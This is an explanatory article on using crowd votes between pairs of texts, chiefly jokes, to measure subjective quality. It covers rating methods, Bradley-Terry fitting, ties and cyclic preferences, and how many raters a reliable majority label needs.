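# Crowd votes between pairs of texts as a measure of subjective quality, and how many raters they need

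## How crowd votes are used to judge generated text

Researchers use crowd votes on pairs of texts to measure qualities that have no objective scale, such as how funny a joke is or how well a story reads. They show people two texts side by side, ask which is better, and count the answers. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the counts to rank their systems, check automatic graders and train new models.

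For example, five people might read the headline "Library Scraps Late Fees After 112 Years" and two jokes written to follow it. Joke A is "Bad news for the man who finally paid his off yesterday." Joke B is "Librarians will return to the older system of looking disappointed." Three people might choose B and two might choose A.

Each of the five is a rater. A crowdworker is a rater whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform. The two jokes form a pair because they answer the same prompt, and each rater's choice between them is a vote. More than half of the raters chose joke B, so B is the majority label. K is the number of votes on each pair (here five), and N is the number of different pairs in the evaluation (here one). With 200 headlines and five raters on each, N would be 200 and the evaluation would need 1,000 votes.

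Researchers use the votes of five raters to estimate the preferences of a larger group, called the target population, such as adults who read the news in English or the users of one app. The preference share, written p, is the fraction of that population that would choose a given text of the pair. If 55% of them would choose joke B over joke A, then p is 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A. If three of the five raters choose B, the estimate of p for B is 0.6. This estimate is unreliable, since one rater switching from B to A would have changed the label.

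### Why funniness has no answer key

A reader who prefers joke A has made no identifiable mistake, whereas a sum has a right answer even if most people get it wrong. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) write in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* that "gold labels", the ones researchers treat as correct, are often better viewed as samples from a distribution of preferences. The three-to-two split over the library jokes is one such sample, and five other raters might have split the other way.

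Researchers in translation and summarising have long used automatic scores as a substitute for human opinion. These scores, of which BLEU and ROUGE are the best known, measure how many words and phrases a machine's text shares with a reference text written by a person. This works tolerably when good answers resemble one another, but good jokes on the same headline mostly don't. If joke A is the reference, joke B shares only the word "the" with it, though three of the five raters liked B better. Changing the end of joke A so that the man paid his fees off "in 1987" keeps ten of the eleven original words but loses the joke. *HumorGen* (2026), a comparison of 15 joke-writing models, uses pairwise preferences instead of BLEU and ROUGE on the grounds that humour is open-ended and subjective.

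### From prompt to label

An evaluation starts with the choice of prompts, which limits how far its result applies, since a system that wins when the prompts are headlines may lose when they ask for puns. Prompts also have to keep systems from repeating memorised text. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 experiment by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25. To prevent this, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), a humour-writing competition, uses news headlines and rare word combinations as prompts.

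Every system then writes under the same conditions, which should include the same number of attempts. The system that Tikhonov and Ivanov built, for example, writes 50 candidates for each prompt and submits the one that a trained selector ranks highest, so votes for its jokes partly reflect the quality of the selector. They also note that the human jokes in such comparisons have often been edited by a comedian or chosen for their popularity, while the machine's jokes are largely unfiltered.

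Researchers pair texts written for the same prompt, as in *HumorRank* (2026), a tournament between joke-writing models. Otherwise, a rater's preference for one topic over another, such as libraries over elections, would affect the vote. The larger test in *HumorGen* compared fifteen systems on 400 prompts, which makes 105 match-ups per prompt and 42,000 pairs in total. Model judges, which are language models that vote in place of people, handled those pairs. Human raters saw 60 pairs, which the researchers had selected by hand. These can serve as a check on the model judges, but they could not be used to rank fifteen systems.

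Next the researchers hide the source, because a rater who knows that a machine wrote a joke may mark it down or up for that reason. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared screen interfaces rather than jokes, but it describes its procedure in unusual detail. The researchers showed all the chatbot answers in the same style of chat window, without revealing which model had written them. Once the label is gone, raters may find it hard to identify the source from the text. A study of comic roasts in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* found that people were poor at guessing whether the author was a human or an AI.

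A random draw then decides which text goes on the left. Some raters favour whichever text they read first, so if system X's text were always on the left, it would get extra votes because of its position. Randomising spreads this advantage evenly between the two systems, although it does not remove the raters' bias.

Raters are mainly volunteers or people hired through paid platforms. Chen and colleagues hired 428 people through Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. All were native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree and a job, and each had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 90%. Filters like these select for careful, attentive raters, but they also narrow the group whose preferences the votes represent. Raters chosen this way would be unsuitable for a study of what teenagers in Manila prefer.

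Raters vote separately and without seeing the tally, because a rater who copies the others adds no evidence. Many voting forms let raters decline to choose. Chen and colleagues offered a tie option. Tikhonov and Ivanov offered two, "both good" and "both bad", on Humor Arena, a small website where they collected 2,543 comparisons of one-line jokes over 391 sessions.

Researchers combine the votes in several ways. Chen and colleagues took three votes on each pair and kept the majority label. Their generated interfaces beat a chat window running the model Claude 3.7 on 84% of pairs, lost on 12% and tied on the rest. The 84% is a win rate. Win rates can also be calculated from individual votes, which generally gives a different number. If two-thirds of raters prefer system X's text on every pair, X wins about 67% of votes, but with enough raters on each pair it wins nearly all the majority labels.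 When many systems compete, researchers usually fit Bradley-Terry ratings, scores chosen so that the difference between two systems' scores predicts the chance that one beats the other. These ratings can rank two systems that were never compared directly, using their results against shared opponents.

### What the labels are for, and what a wrong one does

A majority label counts as wrong if most of the target population would choose the other text. How much harm a wrong label does depends on what the researchers want the labels for.

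A few random labelling errors have little effect on a ranking of systems. Suppose the population would prefer system X's joke on 70% of pairs, and a random fifth of the majority labels are wrong. X is credited with 0.8 of the pairs it should win and 0.2 of those it should lose, so its measured win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Its lead shrinks, but it still ranks higher. Errors that follow a pattern are worse because they can change the order. If hurried raters favour the longer joke, the system that writes longer jokes rises in the ranking, and more votes from the same raters only make the wrong order look more certain.

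Researchers also use human labels to score other judges, such as model judges and reward models. A reward model is a program that learns from human votes to predict which text people will prefer, and its scores then guide the training of a language model. When a label is wrong, a correct choice by the judge counts as an error, and an incorrect choice counts as correct. Random errors in the labels therefore move every score towards 50%, the score of a coin flip. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a judge that always picked the population's favourite would score only 80%, and a judge that was right three times in four would score 65%.

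Tikhonov and Ivanov gave a language model pairs of jokes from three collections and asked only which joke was better. The model agreed with the human label on 41%, 32% and 37% of pairs. By the arithmetic above, random label errors cannot push agreement below 50%, so something else must have lowered it. The model's preferences may have differed systematically from the raters', or the scoring may have counted unusable answers as disagreements.

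When crowd votes are used as training data, scattered errors weaken the signal, though more examples can partly make up for them. A consistent bias is harder to correct, because the model can't distinguish it from taste and applies it to every text it scores. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained preference models on each of their three collections and tested them on the other two. The model trained on Reddit upvotes matched 83% of Reddit's own labels but only 52% and 51% of the labels in the other collections, barely better than guessing. The researchers warn that upvotes depend on when a joke appeared and how many people saw it, so the model may have learned what does well on Reddit. A model trained on labels from recruited raters matched only 64% of the labels in its own collection but carried over far better, matching 72% on Reddit and 66% on Humor Arena.

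### From psychology to public arenas

Paired comparison is much older than language models. Nineteenth-century psychologists had people lift two weights and say which was heavier, to find the smallest difference they could feel. In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone adapted the procedure to measure things that have no physical scale. He assumed that an object makes a slightly stronger or weaker impression each time a person considers it, and that these impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve. When the curves of two objects overlap, people sometimes choose the one with the lower average, so the distance between the averages can be calculated from how often each object is chosen. An even split puts the two objects at the same point on the scale, and an 84% share for one puts them one standard deviation apart, where the standard deviation is that of the difference between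 impressions. Thurstone called this the law of comparative judgment. It applied to opinions on capital punishment as well as to weights, because it didn't require knowing any object's true value. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model, which does the same thing with a simpler curve.

Finding raters was expensive for decades, until Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and made it cheap. According to IEEE Spectrum, it grew out of an internal Amazon tool for assigning work that was easy for people and hard to automate. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) describes how businesses and researchers posted small tasks, which freelancers around the world did for a few cents each. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Researchers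 repeating an older study that used it must now recruit from a different pool of raters.

Public voting arenas rely on visitors instead of recruited raters. The largest, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. Humour researchers have adopted the format, including the organisers of a Spanish joke-writing contest at IberLEF (2026). Votes still take time to arrive, and in July 2026 Arena began publishing automatic scores for models that did not yet have enough of them.

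In an arena, unlike in the library example, the visitor who wrote the request is normally the only person who votes on that pair of answers, so K is one and N runs into the millions. The votes don't show which of two particular answers most people would prefer, but the ranking doesn't require that information.

### Two questions in one

"How many raters?" can therefore mean how many it takes to settle which text in a pair people prefer, or how many it takes to tell two systems apart. Suppose a researcher has 400 votes, with raters and headlines drawn at random. If all 400 go to the two library jokes, the researcher can estimate the preference share to within about five percentage points either way, which settles the pair unless the population is almost evenly divided. The researcher still learns almost nothing about which system writes funnier jokes, because the next headline could go the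 other way. If the votes are spread over 400 headlines, one vote each, the researcher can estimate the win rate between the two systems to within about the same five points, but can't settle any of the individual pairs.

A five-point margin of error is small enough to separate a good system from a poor one, but adjacent systems at the top of a ranking are much closer than that. In early September 2026 the two leading models on Arena stood at 1507 and 1505 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings. The first score was based on 27,189 votes, with a margin of error of five points, and the second on 72,099 votes, with a margin of four. On the usual rating scale, a lead of d points gives the leader a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning a vote, which is 50.3% for a two-point lead. The lead was smaller than either margin of error, so the votes were not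 enough to tell which model was ahead.

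## Asking which of two texts is better

The pairwise vote is one of four common ways to ask people how good texts are. A rater can also score each text alone, for example from 1 to 5, or put a whole list in order. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports a contest between programs that turn data into sentences, in which crowdworkers ranked five outputs at a time from best to worst. In best-worst scaling, the rater sees several texts, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst.

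Suppose raters see A and B with two more jokes about the library headline. Joke C is "Man who has kept a book since 1913 says he always knew they'd crack first." Joke D is "That's a very long time!" A rater who picks C as the best and D as the worst settles five of the six possible pairs: C beats A, B and D, and both A and B beat D. The rater does not rank A against B. Each joke's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst, so it lies between −1 and 1.

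### Why scores are hard to compare

Raters use scales differently. Suppose Maria would give joke A a 3 and joke B a 4, while Tom, a harsher marker, would give them 1 and 2. Both prefer B, but if Maria scores only A and Tom scores only B, A gets the higher score. A vote between A and B avoids this problem because each rater applies the same standard to both jokes.

A single rater's standard also changes over time. For *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers score words and phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The workers scored 180 of these twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second score differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps.

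The same study compared the scale with best-worst scaling on 3,207 words and phrases, with about 64,000 answers for each method. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each method's answers in half, scored the items from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the scale. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. But each answer takes more work, because the rater reads four items and makes two choices, and the researchers did not measure this effort. The extra work matters little for single words and is manageable for sentences, which raters compared in sets of four for *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), but a rater comparing four short stories may well forget the first.

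### The same texts judged both ways

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three experiments in two versions each. Raters scored texts singly in one version, and in the other they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The texts were Wikipedia article introductions, wind forecasts, and short descriptions of pictures of furniture and faces. The table shows the number of statistically significant differences between systems in each version, along with Kendall's W, which measures how similarly the raters ranked the systems on a scale from 0 to 1.

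| Texts and criterion | Judging tasks (scale / pairs) | Differences found (scale / pairs) | Kendall's W (scale / pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 300 / 300 | 19 / 26 of 45 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 300 / 300 | 27 / 24 of 45 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 24 / 34 of 55 | 0.50 / 0.63 |
| Forecasts, readability | 484 / 1,210 | 23 / 32 of 55 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
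| Pictures, clarity | 896 / 3,136 | 7 / 19 of 28 | 0.47 / 0.57 |
| Pictures, fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 15 / 22 of 28 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

Judging pairs revealed more differences than scales did in five of the six comparisons, but in four of those five the pairs method used 2.5 to 3.5 times as many judging tasks. On the Wikipedia texts, where both methods used the same number of tasks, pairs did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. The problem with scales is clearest in the picture descriptions, which raters scored on an unmarked slider. Scores varied more from rater to rater than from system to system, yet raters ranked the systems fairly similarly, so much of the variation came from how they used the slider.

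A new rating method can improve agreement between raters partly because it uses a different scale. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had three crowdworkers judge 100 outputs from each of three systems. On an ordinary six-point scale, agreement about overall quality was 0.41, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.60 when the workers could give any number relative to a reference sentence, such as double its score for a text twice as good. It reached 0.68 when they also ranked the systems' outputs against one another, so most of the improvement came before ranking was added.

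In translation, asking raters simply to choose the better text raised agreement even less. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in several ways. When they marked errors in one translation at a time, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. When they chose the better of two translations, it was 0.238 and 0.240. The main advantage of choosing was that it cost about a third less. Side-by-side agreement was highest for the shortest passages, so the method may suit one-line jokes better than stories.

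The clearest recent evidence for pairs comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts both scored and compared 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts agreed more when comparing paintings (Kendall's W of 0.795) than when scoring them (0.697). They made twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but the gap remained with equal numbers of each. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. Funniness is at least as subjective, so pairs may help there too, although none of these experiments used jokes.

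Comparing texts can also change what people value in them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and pairwise votes on the same chatbot answers, and the two disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Fewer than 58% were reversals, because a pair with equal scores counted as a disagreement whenever raters voted for one answer, and 40.8% of the pairs had equal scores. But raters also seemed to use different standards, giving dense answers higher scores but favouring accuracy when they saw two answers together.

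The choice of method changed which of two systems ranked higher. Bansal and colleagues built both systems to pick the best of several answers, one with a selector trained on votes and the other with a selector trained on scores. When people voted, the vote-trained system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained system led it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

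### What pairs leave out

A pairwise vote doesn't measure how good either text is. If system X beats system Y on 80% of pairs, both may still be writing terrible jokes. One remedy is to include a fixed reference in the comparisons, such as a professional comedian's joke on the same headline, and report how often each system beats it. Zhao and colleagues instead converted the comparison results to a five-point scale, using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points.

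The number of possible pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of texts. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n texts, or 45 for ten texts, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Raters normally compare texts written for the same prompt, so n is usually the number of systems, but it can be larger. Tikhonov and Ivanov generated 50 candidate jokes per headline and would have needed 1,225 comparisons to cover every pair for just one headline. Zhao and colleagues had as many possible pairs in each category of paintings and used only half of them. In a test of that shortcut, the ranking from half the pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. The shortcut works because a model can use votes on some pairs to estimate the results for others.

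### Turning votes into ratings

The usual connection is a random utility model, of which Thurstone's law of comparative judgment is one example. It assigns each text a utility, a number for how much raters like it on average, and lets their impressions vary at random around that number. As Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, votes between texts of similar utility split almost evenly, while a much better text wins nearly every time. Bradley-Terry ratings are estimates of these utilities, and the formula behind them is:

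P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the ratings of the two texts, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With equal ratings, each text has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-rated text a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every rating changes nothing. The formula also gives the gap that exactly matches the votes on a pair, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one text's votes to the other's.

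Suppose 20 people vote on each pair of jokes A, B and C.

| Pair | Votes | Winner's share | Share from fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 12 to 8 | 60% | 62% |
| C against B | 12 to 8 | 60% | 62% |
| C against A | 15 to 5 | 75% | 73% |

The votes on B against A imply a rating gap of ln(12/8), or 0.41, as do the votes on C against B. Together these put C 0.81 above A, but the direct votes between C and A imply a gap of ln(15/5), or 1.10. No set of three ratings matches all three results, so the fitted ratings can only approximate them.

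The standard compromise, called maximum likelihood, is to choose the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. With those ratings, each joke's expected number of wins equals its actual number. C won 27 of its 40 votes, B won 20 and A won 13. B won half, and A fell as far below half as C rose above it, so B can have a rating of 0, C a rating of s and A a rating of −s. C's expected wins are then 20 times its chance of beating B, at a gap of s, plus 20 times its chance of beating A, at a gap of 2s. A value of s = 0.41 gives 25.9 wins, too few, and s = 0.55 gives 27.7, too many. A value of s = 0.49 gives 26.9, close enough to 27.

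The ratings are therefore −0.49 for A, 0 for B and 0.49 for C. Leaderboards often convert such ratings to the scale used in chess. Multiplying by about 174 and adding 1,000, the centre that *HumorRank* uses, gives 915, 1,000 and 1,085.

The same method works when pairs are missing. Without the votes on C against A, we can estimate the odds by multiplying. C is a 1.5 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 1.5 to 1 favourite over A, so C should be a 2.25 to 1 favourite over A. That gives C 69% of the votes, compared with 75% in the direct vote. Chance could easily produce that difference with 20 votes. If joke D meets only C and loses 15 to 5, its rating is 0.49 − 1.10, or −0.61, which places it just below A although nobody has compared the two. The order of A and D is very uncertain, because it depends on a chain of small samples.

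Votes can place all the texts on one rating scale only if a chain of comparisons links every text to every other and no text or group of texts has won all its votes against the rest. A joke that never loses has no finite best-fitting rating, because a higher one always fits a little better. More votes usually solve this, or the researcher can add a rule that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle.

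### Ties, skips and the wording of the question

The simplest version of the question makes every rater choose one of the two texts. The five experts who judged cartoon captions for *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) had no tie option. They were told to "select the caption that is the funniest for the cartoon". Forcing a choice can reveal slight preferences that raters would otherwise report as ties, but it also makes raters with no preference guess.

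A tie option can change the win rate considerably. Suppose that of 100 raters, 30 prefer joke B, 10 prefer joke A and 60 have no preference. If they must choose and the 60 guess evenly, B wins 60% of the votes. If they may declare a tie and the researcher drops the ties, B wins 30 of the remaining 40 votes, or 75%. *HumorRank* counts each tie as half a win for each joke in its secondary Elo ratings, which would bring B back to 60%. A reported win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says how they handled ties. The statistician Roger Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two ratings are equal. Zhao and colleagues used it to check their results.

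Splitting the tie option into "both good" and "both bad" recovers some of the information about quality that a plain vote lacks. If 40% of the votes between two systems are "both bad", neither system is ready to write jokes for the public, whichever wins. But Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded the "both good" and "both bad" votes when they trained their preference models, because those models need a winner.

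A "skip" button is for raters who can't judge, perhaps because they don't know the celebrity in a joke. Researchers should count skips separately, because treating them as ties would make an obscure joke look average. They also need to prevent accidental ties. Belz and Kow's slider started in the middle, so raters who wanted to leave it there had to tick a box to confirm.

The wording of the question determines what the votes measure. "Which joke is funnier?" and "Which joke would you send to a friend?" may have different winners, especially if the funnier joke is rude. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared pairs of literary passages and answered which was better written and which better captured a famous author's style. A passage by that author was also on screen for the second question. The question in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026)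 was further from ordinary preference. Raters read a human-written continuation of a story, then chose which of two other continuations came closest to its effect on the reader. For the comic stories, this meant matching how funny the human-written continuation was, so a continuation could lose because it was funnier than that.

### One overall vote or several criteria

To learn why a text won, researchers often ask raters about separate criteria, either alongside overall quality or instead of it. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows why criteria can't replace the overall question. The study collected eight answers to each of 200 topics from Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a set topic. One topic was a taxi driver who has "awakened", and one answer was "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" Instead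 of voting between pairs, four native Japanese speakers scored each answer from 0 to 4 on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy (how relatable it was) and overall funniness.

Some of the answers were popular jokes that the researchers moved from an unrelated topic. These scored 2.38 for novelty, slightly more than mid-ranked human answers to the right topic, but only 0.68 for funniness, the lowest of any group. Answers that GPT-4.1 wrote to be deliberately serious had the highest relevance, at 3.06, but scored only 0.98 for funniness.

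Averaging the criteria doesn't solve the problem. The five scores other than funniness average 2.21 for the serious answers and 2.17 for GPT-4.1's attempts at jokes. This average would therefore rank the serious answers higher, although raters found the jokes clearly funnier, with a funniness score of 1.62.

Of the five criteria, empathy had the strongest correlation with funniness. Some of that correlation may come from the procedure, because raters who like an answer tend to rate it higher on every criterion. Novikova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between naturalness and overall quality when crowdworkers scored both in the same task on an ordinary scale. The correlation was −0.01 when each criterion had a separate task and the workers judging naturalness no longer saw the data that the text was supposed to express.

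If the aim is to learn which joke people prefer, raters should give their overall vote first. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an Indian speech comparison, raters chose the better of two recordings overall, and the website locked that answer before showing six more specific questions, so raters could not revise their preference to fit their explanations. In *StoryBox* (2025), raters instead chose between two stories criterion by criterion, which leaves the researchers to decide how much each criterion counts.

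### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each text a single number, so it can't represent a crowd that prefers one joke to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This can happen even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Take three more jokes about the library's late fees:

- The pun: "Asked how it will cope without them, the library said, 'Fine.'"
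- The dark joke: "Most of the borrowers who would benefit are dead."
- The absurd joke: "Several overdue books have already started walking home."

Suppose 100 raters fall into three groups with different tastes.

| Raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Pun | Dark | Absurd |
| 33 | Dark | Absurd | Pun |
| 32 | Absurd | Pun | Dark |

The pun beats the dark joke by 67 votes to 33, because the first and last groups prefer it. The dark joke beats the absurd one by 68 to 32, but the absurd joke beats the pun by 65 to 35. Each majority label is correct for its own pair, but no ranking of the three jokes agrees with all three labels. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Asking each rater to rank the whole list would not help, since every rater here already has a clear ranking.

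Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to these votes hides the disagreement. Across two match-ups each, the pun wins 102 of 200 votes, the dark joke 101 and the absurd joke 97. The ratings are therefore nearly equal, which implies that every pair should split almost evenly, but every pair splits about two to one. The pun has the highest rating, although 65% of raters prefer the absurd joke to it. More votes from the same population would only confirm these shares.

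Missing pairs make the error worse. If nobody had compared the pun with the absurd joke, the ratings would fit the other two pairs exactly but predict that the pun gets 81% of the vote against the absurd joke, when its true share is 35%.

When preferences run in a circle, a text's rating also depends on which other texts are in the comparison. Suppose a second dark joke is added, as popular as the first. The pun now has two opponents that it beats easily, so its share of votes rises from 51% to 56%, while the absurd joke's falls from 49% to 43%, even though nobody's taste has changed. The same could happen on a leaderboard of systems with distinct comic styles if several developers released models that favour dark humour.

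Individual raters can contradict themselves in the same way, for example by choosing the cleverer joke in one pair and the more surprising one in the next. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of model judges, lists such circular preferences among the weaknesses of comparative judging.

To measure how common circles are among real jokes, a researcher needs direct votes on all three pairs in at least a sample of trios, with enough votes on each pair to tell a real majority from one due to chance. If every rater's order of three jokes were random, with all six orders equally likely, a large crowd would produce a circle about 9% of the time. Shared tastes make circles rarer, because if most raters agree on which joke is worst, that joke loses to both of the others and can't be part of a circle.

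## What a majority label can be true of

When three of five raters choose joke B, the researcher records B as the funnier joke. That record could mean any of four things:

1. Most of these raters chose B.
2. Most of the target population would choose B.
3. B has a preference share of a certain size, such as 60%.
4. B is the better joke in some further sense, such as being cleverer, whatever most people prefer.

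A label on a single pair can be true of one of these and false of another. Suppose the target population is adults who read the news in English, and 55% of them would choose joke A, about the man who paid his late fees yesterday. The label B is then true of the five raters but false of the population. This kind of error is common, because a joke that 45% of the population prefers wins about 41% of five-rater votes. The raters' 60% also overstates B's share by 15 percentage points. A comedy writer might still call B the better joke, because A would work for any abolished charge, while B depends on what librarians are like.

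A majority label can be read as several different claims, and each needs different evidence. Counting the votes shows which text the raters preferred. Finding which text a wider population prefers takes a fair sample of that population, and measuring the size of the majority usually takes a larger sample. A count of preferences can't show by itself that one text is better in any sense beyond being preferred.

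### The argument for trusting the majority

Ground truth is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they score a program. The argument for using majority labels as ground truth runs like this:

1. The target population has a preference share for each pair.
2. The raters are independent random draws from that population.
3. With enough draws, the majority among the raters matches the majority in the population.
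4. The label is therefore true of the population.

Someone may choose joke A on Monday and joke B on Friday, or change their answer when the jokes swap places. A researcher can allow for this by defining the preference share as the probability that a random member of the population, asked this question on a random day with the jokes in a random order, would choose B. This definition allows raters to be inconsistent, as Thurstone's model already assumes, but the share holds only for one wording of the question.

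A majority label is harder to interpret when some raters like both jokes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces disagreement between raters to real differences in judgement, lapses of attention, and people having to choose when they find more than one answer reasonable. Without a tie option those people guess, so B can get 60% of the votes even if fewer than half of people find it funnier. The label is then true of which joke most people would choose, but not of which one most people find funnier.

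Keeping the votes secret is also not enough to make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still vote alike because of common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language or a hot room. For questions of taste, many common causes are harmless. If every rater knows that libraries charge for late books, so does nearly everyone in the population, and that knowledge helps determine what share of the population prefers each text. The researcher has to draw the raters at random, but the raters don't have to think differently from one another.

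Influences that affect the raters but not the general population bias the majority label. Suppose a researcher collects every vote on the day after a television comedian told joke A. Many raters have just heard it and find it stale. Even 10,000 votes would then precisely measure only that day's preferences. Spreading the votes over several weeks would fix this, but not an unrepresentative pool of raters.

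Many evaluations use three or five raters, but even with a fair sample, a reliable majority can require far more. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculated that if each voter has a 60% chance of choosing an option, a majority of 51 voters chooses it 92.6% of the time. If each voter's chance is 51%, a majority of 1,001 voters chooses it only 73.7% of the time.

One defence of using few raters is that most wrong labels fall on close pairs, where either joke would please about half the audience. This is a good defence for an editor who needs one joke for a newsletter, but a poor one for a researcher scoring a model judge, because a wrong label on a 51-to-49 pair counts against the judge as much as one on a 90-to-10 pair.

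Given a fair sample and enough votes, the argument therefore shows only which of two jokes most of a population would choose when asked a particular question, not that the joke is better in any further sense.

### Condorcet's jurors

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns jurors voting on whether a defendant is guilty, a question with a correct answer. Suppose the jurors vote independently and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being correct. Then the chance that the majority is correct rises toward 100% as the jury grows, with the number of jurors kept odd to avoid ties.

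List and Goodin's figures for jurors also apply to raters comparing texts, including jokes, because a randomly chosen rater picks a text with a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it.

The assumption that each voter is right more often than not means something different for raters than for jurors. Jurors judge a fact about the defendant, and the assumption can be false. If a convincing witness is lying, each juror may be more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. For raters, if the "correct" joke is defined as the one that most of the population would choose, a random rater is more likely than not to choose it. The assumption is then true by definition, but a large crowd's vote only shows which joke that population prefers.

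If everyone in the target population voted on the two jokes, the result could not be wrong about which one most of them chose, whereas a jury made up of every citizen could still convict an innocent person.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia article explains, jury theorems require a correct answer that does not depend on who votes or how. The share of a population that prefers one text meets this requirement when the five raters are a sample of that population, because its tastes exist before they vote. The claim that one text is funnier, whatever people prefer, meets it only if humour has a standard apart from popularity. In 1757 the philosopher David Hume proposed the joint verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics as such a standard for the arts. A researcher who accepts Hume's standard can treat crowd votes as evidence about it, but must then show that ordinary raters choose the critics'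 favourite more often than not. If hurried raters prefer obvious jokes and critics prefer subtle ones, extra votes make the label more likely to be wrong by Hume's standard.

Votes can also create the right answer instead of finding it. List and Goodin contrast the epistemic view of democracy, in which voting tracks an independent truth, with the procedural view, in which an outcome is right because a proper procedure produced it. A caption contest with a public vote is procedural, because the rules make the caption with the most votes the winner, and no later survey can show that the voters made a mistake. A survey also cannot refute a majority label that is used only to report what the raters chose. But if a researcher uses the label to predict other people's choices, a survey could refute that prediction.

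Applying Condorcet's theorem too literally also leads to bad readings of close votes. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a 12-to-0 verdict with a 507-to-493 verdict. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, Condorcet's formula for the chance that the majority is right is:

c^m / (c^m + (1 − c)^m)

Here c is each juror's chance of being right and m is the majority's lead in votes. Only the lead matters, so the 507-to-493 verdict, with a lead of 14, is more likely to be right than the unanimous one, with a lead of 12. If c is 0.6, their chances of being right are 99.7% and 99.2%.

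This would be wrong for jokes. The formula treats c as known, so each vote for one side cancels a vote for the other and only the lead counts as evidence. With jokes, the researcher is trying to learn the share, and a 507-to-493 vote suggests that it is close to 50%. If every possible share is equally likely beforehand, the probability that most of the population prefers the winner is 99.99% after a 12-to-0 vote but only about 67% after a 507-to-493 vote.

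### Two ways to divide an audience

Suppose exactly half the population would choose joke A and half joke B. Any odd number of raters will produce a majority label, and a second group of the same size will contradict it half the time. More votes do not help, because a thousand votes on such a pair typically give one joke a lead of about 25, which can look convincing but is due to chance. The label is true of the raters, but the population has no majority for it to match. Exact ties are rare in a large population, but a share of 50.1% is no different in practice.

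An even split can also mean either that nobody has a preference and everyone guesses, or that half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Asking the same people again a week later would distinguish the two cases, because guessers would repeat their first choice about half the time, while people with firm preferences would almost always repeat theirs.

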